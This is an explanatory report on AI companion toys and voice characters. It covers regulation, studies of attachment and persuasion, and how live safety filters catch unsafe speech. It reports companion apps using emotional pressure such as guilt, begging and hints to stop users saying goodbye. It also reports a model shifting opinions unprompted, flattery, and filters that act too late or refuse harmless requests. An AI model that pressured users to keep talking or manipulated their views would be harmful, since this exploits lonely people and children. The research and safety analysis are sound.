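Enforcement is hard to verify from outside. FoloToy kept advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1 after OpenAI suspended its access, while OpenAI said the company was still cut off. The advertising may have been false, or FoloToy may have regained access under another name, and a parent reading the box can't tell which.

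Amazon has to set rules for both its own assistant, Alexa+, and the toys it sells. It began removing most children's AI toys from its store in late 2026 and now requires brands to get its approval before selling them there. The rule covers toys whose AI features a parent can switch off, and products labelled for ages 14 and up if their design or marketing is aimed at younger children. The second provision closes a loophole that campaigners had found in many listings, which promoted a toy for 3-year-olds while giving its age range as 16 to 18.

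The removals covered eight brands, including Miko and Curio, whose toys had done comparatively well in PIRG's tests. A brand can return once Amazon is satisfied, so Amazon's standard will greatly affect which toys American children can buy. The company has said that toys must offer child-appropriate experiences. If it tests them only with short, direct questions, toys like the Bunny and the Panda could pass.

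### American law on companion chatbots and toys

California and New York have gone furthest in regulating companion chatbots. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of these chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition does not exclude voice-based chatbots.

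National Law Review's *California AI Toy Bill Brings Software Behavior Into Product Safety* (2026) describes the bill's exemptions. One covers standalone voice assistants that neither sustain relationships nor produce replies likely to stir emotion. A kitchen speaker that sets timers would qualify. Fennel probably wouldn't if he remembered last night's boat and asked Maya about her day. Telling stories could also disqualify him, since good stories stir emotion.

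Another exemption covers video game characters that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. A pirate captain who talks only about the ship could qualify. But that captain could not step out of the story to help a player in despair, so a developer relying on the exemption would need another part of the game to provide that help.

The table lists the main state and federal measures.

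| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Reminders that the user is talking to a chatbot |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 | Reminders at the start and every three hours; referral to crisis services |
| California SB 867 | Signed 10 September 2026; lasts until 1 January 2031 | No sale of toys with companion chatbots for under-16s |
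| New York's toy ban | Signed November 2026; runs for five years from 22 February 2027 | No sale of toys with AI companions for children of 12 and under |
| California SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; starts 1 July 2027 | Self-harm protocols, with risk assessments and independent audits from 2029 |
| New York bill on chatbots for minors | Passed by the legislature; not yet law in September 2026 | Age verification; no features that simulate emotional relationships |
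| Federal GUARD Act | Proposed in October 2025 | Would ban companion chatbots for minors |

The reminders suit typed conversation better than speech. New York's law requires conspicuous notices, according to the New York Governor's Office's *Letter Notifies AI Companions About New Safeguards*. A toy without a screen would presumably have to speak them. With three hours between notices, a child would usually hear one before a bedtime story and none during it, when the character seems most alive.

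Both toy bans depend on what a product can do. ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years* (2026) explains that New York's ban covers toys with software that imitates a continuing human relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking about the user's feelings. The ban does not cover dolls with recorded phrases. Sellers who break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

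California's ban covers only physical products, so it would stop a shop from selling Fennel inside a plush badger but leave Fennel available on a parent's phone. The phone version might instead come under SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires operators to notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

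Another California law may reduce the need to guess a child's age from speech. From 1 January 2027, companies that make operating systems must ask for age information when someone sets up an account. Apps can then request an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* (2026) gives this date and predicts legal challenges to several of the new laws. Like ChatGPT's age prediction, the bracket is tied to the account, so it may not match the person speaking.

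In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report on how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. The order sets no rules for what a spoken character may do.

### Whether to ban them

Supporters of a ban argue that the toys could harm children even if they never mention knives or sex. In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), Rachel Franz of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues that the toys invade children's privacy, create false trust and friendship, and take up time they would otherwise spend with people. Better filters would not fix these problems. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's law, describes it as a pause while a state task force studies the effects on children.

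A parent can't be expected to notice a fault that appears after 20 minutes, in another room, and may be missing from the transcript. Alilo's second failure also suggests that regulators can't rely on a maker's word that it has fixed the problem.

The Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and favours studying the toys' safety while they remain on sale. It has a commercial interest, but its objection to blunt rules has some merit. Kumma and Miko 3 improved a good deal within a year of bad publicity. California's ban applies to any toy with a companion chatbot, however good its filters or parental controls, and makers have little reason to build safer toys if they can't sell them.

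No one has yet shown how often these toys harm children. The product tests show what adults can get the toys to say, and the Cambridge study found more awkward play than danger. Supporters of a pause can fairly reply that waiting for proof would mean experimenting on toddlers.

Broader bans face a stronger objection. The Business Council of New York State argues, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, that the state's bill defines chatbots too broadly and would cut young people off from increasingly essential tools. Teenagers would notice the loss, since 70 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds used AI for help with homework in a Common Sense Media survey reported in Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026). In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from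 under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would never hold sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. No company could honestly have given that assurance, judging by the evidence from long conversations.

A temporary ban on companion toys for young children is easier to defend than a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. A 4-year-old would lose little, because a toy could still tell stories that a person has written and checked. Miko already lets parents switch off the chatbot and keep the robot's preloaded games and stories. Under California's law, Miko would have to remove the chatbot even though parents can switch it off.

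## Attachment, persuasion and manipulation by a spoken character

Attachment is an emotional bond with the character, such as when a player misses the pirate captain during a week's holiday. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, such as when the captain talks the player into supporting a real ban on whaling. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving someone or exploiting a weakness. The captain manipulates the player if he sobs that he will die alone unless the player keeps talking, and guilt makes the player stay.

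Attachment, persuasion and manipulation can each happen without the others. A child can love Fennel, the badger storyteller, without changing any opinion, and a stranger on the telephone can persuade someone honestly. A clumsy trick can keep a user talking to a character they find annoying. Attachment isn't harmful in itself, since people have always been fond of characters in books. The worry is emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, an AI system.

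### What a voice and a character could add

Between people, a warm tone usually signals affection, and a listener may respond to it without thinking about where it comes from. A voice model also answers almost at once at any hour, which would seem unusually devoted in a friend.

A persona can claim to have thoughts and feelings. It is normal for a fictional ship's captain to say "I worried about you all night", but the line is false if the user takes it as a statement about the software. The story can also make leaving feel like abandonment, for example when a user stops an adventure while a frightened crew is still on a sinking ship.

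A character's apparent authority can make it more persuasive. For example, a ship's doctor with a calm, elderly voice may sound more believable about medicine than an ordinary assistant giving the same advice.

xAI's Ani combined several of these features. xAI added this animated, speaking companion to its Grok app in July 2025, in the form of a flirtatious young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation. The app kept a score of the user's relationship with her. Kind or curious remarks raised the score, and higher levels unlocked more intimate behaviour. Affection thus became a way to make progress in a game, which gave users a reason to keep talking even when they had nothing to say. Ani's design shows that a company can build a product around attachment, but it is not evidence of what happens to the people who use it.

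### The four-week trial of text and voice

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial of those effects with ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. The average age was 39.9, and about 70 per cent had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

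The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of ChatGPT, all based on GPT-4o:

- **Text:** ChatGPT with its default behaviour.
- **Neutral voice:** Advanced Voice Mode with instructions to be professional and emotionally distant.
- **Engaging voice:** Advanced Voice Mode with instructions to be more responsive and expressive.

They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of someone's life.

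The table gives the estimated differences at the end of the trial. The two voice columns compare people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, and the last column shows how outcomes varied with daily use across all groups.

| Outcome | Scale | Neutral voice against text | Engaging voice against text | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
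| Socialising with people | 0–5 | – | +0.03 (uncertain) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

At equal usage, people in the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group. The largest difference was 0.11 on a five-point scale.

The advantages shrank with heavier use. Among people who talked for longer each day, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed. These differences were not clear for the engaging voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that the neutral voice's coldness may have contributed, since it more often failed to offer support when someone needed it.

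Holding usage equal also hides one way in which a voice could do harm. People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. If a pleasant voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, an analysis that holds time constant leaves that effect out. The engaging voice's advantage of 0.11 would disappear if each of its 1.81 extra minutes added more than about 0.06 points of dependence:

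0.11 / (6.16 − 4.35) ≈ 0.06

Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent, but the trial can't show whether the extra talking caused this, because nobody was randomly assigned to talk for longer. People who were becoming lonely may have chosen to talk more.

Several other features of the design limit the results:

- **No group went without a chatbot.** Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised less, but the season or the holidays could explain both changes.
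- **The voice groups also had different personalities.** No group used Advanced Voice Mode with its default behaviour, so the trial can't separate the effect of speech from the effect of the instructions.
- **More than 60 per cent of recruits did not finish.** People who disliked their version may have been more likely to leave.
- **The first measurement of dependence came after a week of use.** Any bond that formed in the first few days was already part of the starting point.
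- **Heavy use was not very heavy.** The person who used ChatGPT most averaged less than 28 minutes a day, which is about the length of one long pirate game.

The trial also included no fictional character with a name, a past and feelings of its own; the engaging voice was ChatGPT with a livelier manner. Participants were randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and in an exploratory analysis, those given a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended up lonelier (by 0.17) and more dependent (by 0.16). These differences are larger than any between voice and text, but the researchers looked at many such characteristics, so the result needs to be tested again before developers rely on it to choose a character's voice.

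### Why voice looks more emotional outside the trial

A companion analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use seems at first to contradict the trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search 398,707 conversations from late 2024 for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. Most of these signs appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

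In the trial, by contrast, the text group's conversations contained the most emotional content, and its members revealed more about themselves. Fang and colleagues point out that typing is more private than speaking, especially in public.

The difference most likely arises because ChatGPT's ordinary users choose how to talk to it, and someone who wants company may open the voice mode. Random assignment removes that choice, and the apparent emotional pull of voice disappeared under it. People also type for a lot of routine work, such as getting a spreadsheet formula, which lowers the share of text conversations with any emotional content.

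Conversations in ChatGPT's older, cascaded voice mode support this reading. The language model in that mode never received the user's tone of voice, yet its conversations showed slightly more emotional signs than those in Advanced Voice Mode. If hearing and answering emotion in the voice were the main cause, Advanced Voice Mode should have shown more. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the newer mode.

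Emotional use of these products also varies widely between people, so a safety test that reports only averages could miss nearly everyone at risk. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Most rarely or never showed a given sign of emotional use. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. Over time, emotional use stayed level or fell for most users, but it rose for a small group.

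The trial had a similar pattern. Among the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is also the condition closest to a companion character.

OpenAI employees took part in both studies, and OpenAI has since replaced the models studied. The 2025 findings may no longer hold, because GPT-Live's faster replies and listening sounds could strengthen attachment, and GPT-Live-1.1 reportedly has weaker results on emotional reliance.

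### Loneliness among young people who use AI for company

Adults in a paid trial may differ from teenagers who seek out a companion. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the survey, states that 33 per cent use AI for company, rising to 50 per cent among daily AI users. The survey did not ask specifically about voice.

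Researchers found that young people who used AI for company had about 70 per cent higher odds of reporting high loneliness than those who didn't, after adjusting for other factors, according to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, a Portuguese report. The share who are very lonely rises by less than 70 per cent. For example, if 25 in 100 young people who don't use AI for company are very lonely, their odds are 25 to 75, or 0.33. Odds 70 per cent higher are 0.57, which is about 36 in 100.

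That is still a sizeable difference, but it could arise in at least three ways. Lonely people may turn to AI because they want someone to talk to. Talking to AI may leave less time for friends and so make people lonelier. Or something else, such as moving to a new town or being ill for months, may cause both. Adjusting for other factors helps only with those the survey measured.

A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures loneliness and AI use at the same time. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time to see which came first, or assign AI companions at random. In the trial by Phang and colleagues, people who were lonelier at the start also had more emotional conversations, which offers some support for the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

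The samples were also not random in 14 of the 16 countries, so even the 33 per cent is approximate. The question covered anyone who had used AI as a companion or friend, which could include people who tried it once. In the typical country, 93 per cent of young people had a close friend they saw in person, so most AI companionship seems to add to friendship rather than replace it.

### Characters that resist a goodbye

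The best evidence of manipulation by AI characters comes from text conversations. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, using GPT-4o to play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges of small talk, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

Five of the apps used some form of emotional pressure to try to stop the user leaving, in 37.4 per cent of their replies on average. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and never did this, so a companion app can evidently be built without such pressure.

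The researchers then tested whether the pressure works. In one experiment, 1,161 adults exchanged typed messages with a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or a line based on one of the apps' tactics. The table shows how much participants wrote and how long they stayed after saying goodbye.

| Jessie's reply | Average messages afterwards | Average seconds afterwards |
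|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs, and claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the plain goodbye did. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in response to the other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read a sample of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the people had said again that they were leaving. Many stayed out of politeness, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

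The hint was the most effective tactic and among the least resented. In a separate experiment, people who read it were no more inclined to give up the app or criticise it publicly than people who read a neutral reply. The begging and the grabbed arm did put people off. A company that monitors only complaints would therefore remove those two tactics and keep the more effective hint.

A long friendship was not necessary either. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

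Nobody has repeated this experiment in speech, though in PIRG's toy tests Miko 3 similarly responded to a farewell by promising to stay. Voice could make the pressure stronger, because it is harder to cut off a trembling voice than to ignore a line of text. It could also make the manipulation more obvious, since a badly acted sob is easy to dismiss.

Stories complicate the matter because cliffhangers also work by hinting at something untold. When the captain spots a strange sail just as the chapter ends, he is doing what a good storyteller should. The sail is part of the entertainment until the player says goodbye, but introducing it after that works against a decision the player has already made. A developer could instruct the character to say goodnight when the user wants to stop and to save any surprise for the next session.

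### Whether speech persuades more than writing

Typed conversations with AI can already change minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that when British adults discussed political questions with language models, the conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect was still present a month later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive in typed dialogue than people who persuade for a living.

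Most of that persuasive power seems to come from facts and arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026), which also used text, varied how an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The effect dropped sharply only when the researchers told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Asking the AI to be brief cut the average conversation from 1,226 words to 588 with no clear loss of effect. The short replies typical of speech therefore do not necessarily make a voice model less persuasive. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them also made no clear difference.

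Experiments with spoken conversation are newer. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 616 people in Britain either to talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes or, in the control group, to record their own views. The topic was whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Some participants spoke to a model instructed to hold one of those positions, and others to a model with no assigned position. Nobody instructed the model to persuade.

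People rated their view before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Compared with the control group, the model that argued "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards that position, and the one that argued "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards "too far". Even the model with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so a spoken character can influence opinion without anyone having planned it.

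The model also argued less well for the position that changed people's views less. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the reasons given by only 24.5 per cent of the people who disagreed, and it changed the subject more often. Participants still rated the two sides as about equally persuasive.

Frantzi and colleagues also checked the transcripts for flattery and avoidance of real disagreement. People whose conversations had these features liked the conversation more and felt that the model agreed with them, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. This fits the idea that people become attached through warmth but are persuaded by arguments. The evidence is limited, however, because nearly every conversation contained flattery, leaving only about 40 of 452 for comparison. The estimated effect on opinions is −0.05, with a margin of error of roughly half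 a point either way, so flattery could change opinions as much as the weaker of the two assigned positions did.

That experiment can't show whether speech persuades more than text, because everyone in it spoke. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI changed people's opinions in both typed and spoken debates. But only 24 people took part by voice, and they could also read a transcript on screen. That is enough to show that spoken persuasion works, but not to compare it with text.

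*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a larger comparison, favours speech, with a complication. In the study, 576 Americans chose between everyday products twice. Between the two rounds, some typed to a chatbot about the environment, some spoke about it with one of four animated characters, and a control group had no conversation. The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman.

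All four characters led people to pick more sustainable products than the chatbot did. The unnamed woman gives the fairest comparison, since she and the chatbot had the same facts and a similarly plain identity. But she had a face as well as a voice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the other. The typed chatbot also did almost no better than no conversation. That is surprising, since typed persuasion works well elsewhere, and it may mean that this chatbot was a weak baseline.

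The four characters' effects did not differ clearly, so a famous or lovable persona added little at first. The whale's effect may have lasted longer. Two months later, people who had talked to it still chose more sustainable products than the control group, though direct tests did not show that it outperformed the other characters. Half of the participants had dropped out by then, and no one spent any money. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn also cite an earlier project in which text, voice and avatar versions of a user's future self had similar effects.

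Whether an AI agent sounds male or female seems to have little overall effect on how persuasive it is. *The Sound of Persuasion* reports an experiment in which 4,300 people spoke by telephone with AI agents that had the same instructions but either a male-sounding or a female-sounding voice. The two were equally persuasive overall, but the female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. A voice that resembles the listener's own may have a stronger effect. Nautilus reports research in which people found such voices more persuasive. A company that can copy voices could exploit this, probably without the listener knowing.

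*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports typed experiments in which the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act most. Information explained the change in attitudes but not in behaviour. A voice or a character could therefore affect what people do even if it adds little to an argument, which would fit the whale experiment's results on product choices. A direct test would give people the same conversation in text and in speech, with no face on the screen, and measure both their opinions and their actions.

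### What the law counts as manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI outright. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To come under the main ban, a system has to meet every part of a long test:

1. It uses techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
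2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A captain character might beg the player not to leave. If the developer wrote the begging into the character's instructions, the technique is probably manipulative on purpose. If the model instead learned to beg in training without anyone asking for it, a company could argue that there was no purpose. The next two parts are easier to show, because De Freitas and colleagues' experiment compares people who received the pressure with similar people who did not, which is the kind of evidence a regulator would want.

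Significant harm is the difficult part to prove. In that experiment, the most effective tactic kept people for about 82 extra seconds, which no court is likely to call significant. A regulator would have to show that the minutes add up to something serious, such as lost sleep, large payments or withdrawal from other people. The four-week trial found that heavy use was associated with poorer wellbeing, but could not show that one caused the other. A single disaster, such as a character encouraging a user to hurt themselves, would meet the harm test much more easily than steady pressure on thousands of users to keep talking.

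Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This ban doesn't require a deceptive technique, so it fits cases such as a talking toy that pleads with a four-year-old. But it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and it doesn't name loneliness, so a lawyer would have to argue that an isolated adult is in a vulnerable social situation.

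Ordinary persuasion remains legal, as it should. A character doesn't break Article 5 by giving honest reasons for recycling, or by telling a story so engaging that listeners don't want it to end. American state laws on companion chatbots mostly avoid the question of manipulation and instead require reminders and crisis referrals. These rules are much easier to enforce, since a regulator can check whether a reminder was given without proving how it affected the listener. However, a user who knows that the captain is software may still find it hard to end the call.

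## How safeguards act while the model is speaking

A listener hears each word as the model says it, so a filter can't remove a word once it has been spoken. With a typed reply, the company has some chance of stopping a bad response before anyone reads it, because the app can hold the text back while a filter checks it or delete a sentence that the user hasn't reached yet.

At 150 words a minute, a voice model says 2.5 words a second, so a check that takes two seconds lets about five words through. If the model is playing a pirate captain who recites a gunpowder recipe, the check might stop it after one ingredient and before any quantities, but a sexual remark to a child could already be complete.

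A check that works on whole sentences also has to wait for the sentence to end. Counting from the start of an unsafe sentence, the user hears roughly this many words:

words heard = 2.5 × (seconds to say the sentence + seconds to check it − seconds the app holds the sound back)

A twelve-word sentence takes 4.8 seconds to say. If the app plays the audio without delay and checks the sentence once it ends, a two-second check lets the user hear the entire sentence and five words of the next one. To block the whole sentence, the app would have to delay the audio by 6.8 seconds.

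Even a two-second hold would spoil most conversations. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, could respond in 0.32 seconds on average, so the hold would make the wait about seven times as long. In a full-duplex conversation, each "mm-hm" would also arrive two seconds late. Cascaded systems are easier to filter because the language model produces text, and a filter can check a sentence before the synthesiser turns it into speech. A full-duplex model probably has much less speech ready in advance, since its next words depend on what the user is doing now.

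Research on text suggests two ways to save time. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks each sentence while the model keeps writing. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates from an unfinished reply how harmful the likely continuations are, so it can intervene before anything unsafe appears. It intervened on time more often, and missed fewer unsafe replies, than a comparable filter trained to find the point where a reply becomes unsafe. Stories would be a hard test for this forecasting, because a line like "The captain raised his cutlass and" could continue in many violent ways, most of which would be fine in a pirate game.

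### The layers in GPT-Live

OpenAI describes several layers of protection for GPT-Live in ChatGPT:

1. Safety training teaches the model to give a safe reply in the first place.
2. Automated checks examine what the user says and what the model generates as the conversation unfolds.
3. If a check detects something potentially unsafe, the system can steer the model towards a safer reply or interrupt it.
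4. The system can play a spoken safety message.
5. It can show support resources on the screen.
6. In higher-risk cases, it can end the voice conversation.
7. Afterwards, OpenAI uses the same monitoring, review and enforcement as for its text models to detect abuse and measure how common problems are.

Each step from steering to ending the call is more intrusive than the last, though OpenAI doesn't say that the system tries them in that order. With steering, the captain might turn from the powder to the noise of the gun deck in mid-sentence, and the player might never notice. For conversations about self-harm, OpenAI adapted ChatGPT's existing support for voice, including offers of expert-vetted crisis helplines. OpenAI may also notify a linked parent if a teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

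Safety training is the only layer that adds no delay, so the other layers matter less if it works well. OpenAI's testers attacked the model with the system-level safeguards switched off, a sensible way to test the training alone. They began before the model had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI concluded that it had robust fixes for the problems the testers found, such as sexual content and emotional reliance, but it published no results from these attacks.

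It has also published no figures on the live interventions, so nobody outside the company can tell how quickly they act, how often they end a call, or how many of those calls were harmless.

These protections may not come with the model. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-Live-1 for outside developers mentions none of the live interventions, but it says the model supplies transcripts of the user's speech and the text of its own replies. The developer of Fennel, the badger storyteller, could run a filter on both, and would need to decide what a child hears when the filter finds something.

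### What OpenAI's 2024 safeguards covered

The *GPT-4o System Card* of August 2024 describes OpenAI's earlier approach, which relied mostly on transcripts. A moderation model checked transcripts of what the user and GPT-4o had said, and blocked output in certain high-severity categories. OpenAI considered erotic and violent speech more evocative than the same content in writing, so it added a stricter rule that blocked the reply if the transcript of the user's speech contained a request for such material.

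This rule would have caused problems in a pirate game, where players may well say they are stabbing someone. It might also explain some complaints about Advanced Voice Mode, such as one from a user who met refusals while discussing Roman emperors, though nobody has shown that it does.

Another safeguard was a classifier that compared GPT-4o's voice with the preset one while the model was speaking and blocked the output if they didn't match. This guarded against the model's occasional imitation of the user's voice. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4 or 5 of every 100 alarms were false. OpenAI acknowledged that its moderation could be too strict in languages other than English, disconnecting more conversations than necessary. It reported no results for character voices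 such as a growl or a squeak, which this kind of classifier might misidentify as a different speaker.

Neither the transcript filter nor the voice check dealt with non-verbal sounds. OpenAI said in a footnote that it had not designed its safeguards against erotic and violent speech to cover moans, screams or gunshots, although there was some evidence that GPT-4o refused requests for sound effects. Music had separate filters, and during the limited early release OpenAI told the model not to sing at all.

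The testers also found signs that safety weakened when the user's audio was noisy, echoing or poor, or when something interrupted the model as it spoke. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal. It still matters for newer models, because full-duplex conversation encourages interruptions and children interrupt often.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript filter could pass the captain's line "Come below with me" even if the voice sounded like a child's or a scream followed, because neither would appear in the transcript. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) presents a test of such cases and a filter to catch them. The test has more than 10,000 clips in 17 languages, covering dangerous sounds, imitations of public figures, and combinations such as a child's voice with sexual content.

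Their filter has two parts that can run at the same time. One classifies the sound, giving scores for features such as a child's voice or gunfire. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and scores the words. Written rules then combine the scores. A rule might block a clip if both of these hold:

*s*(child's voice) ≥ *τ*₁ and *c*(sexual content) ≥ *τ*₂

Here *s* is a score for the sound, *c* is a score for the words, and each *τ* is a threshold the company chooses. The company can change a rule without retraining either part, so a children's app and a phone line for adults could share one filter.

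The table compares AudioGuard with general audio models that the researchers instructed to act as filters. Accuracy is in per cent, and a speech clip counts as correct only if the filter judged both the sound and the words correctly. The last column shows how many words would be spoken during the delay, at 150 words a minute.

| Filter | Speech clips | Non-speech sounds | Average over seven tests | Seconds per clip | Words spoken during the check |
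|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 19.4 | 37.9 | 52.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5 | 59.7 | 49.9 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7 | 74.9 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 8.1 |
| AudioGuard | 83.2 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The general models often recognised that the words were unsafe but failed to detect that the voice was a child's or a celebrity's. The more accurate of these models were mostly slower, which is a drawback for live speech. Their delays are for finished clips, so a conversation would add the time taken to say the words.

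AudioGuard's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Kang and colleagues trained it on their own categories of risk, while the other models were given only a prompt. They also timed AudioGuard on their own hardware and the commercial models over the internet. Some of the published scores are also inconsistent. On one set of clips, AudioGuard judged both sound and words correctly 89.0 per cent of the time but the sound alone 79.0 per cent of the time, which is impossible under the stated scoring.

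The test shows that transcript filters miss some unsafe clips, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers used only unsafe clips that a standard transcript filter had already missed.

OpenAI says GPT-Live has some new safeguards specifically for voice, but does not say whether its content checks use the audio or a transcript. Where its safety systems rely on the provisional written messages, an early check may act on words that the system is about to correct.

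### GPT-Live's two test sets

OpenAI tested how safely the GPT-Live models reply, comparing them with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode. One set of prompts came from real conversations that users had agreed to share. For the other set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, aimed them at difficult cases, and turned them into speech. Hate and gore appeared only in the synthetic set. The scores appear to be the share of replies that passed, so 1 would be perfect. These are the results for the full-size models:

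| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
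| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The mini models scored as follows:

| Category | Real prompts: Advanced Voice Mode mini | Real prompts: GPT-Live-1 mini | Synthetic prompts: Advanced Voice Mode mini | Synthetic prompts: GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
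| Self-harm | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Personal data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.82 | 0.98 |

GPT-Live-1 improved most clearly on illicit behaviour, failing on 3 per cent of the real prompts, compared with 26 per cent for its predecessor. These percentages do not describe ordinary use, because OpenAI made both sets of prompts deliberately hard.

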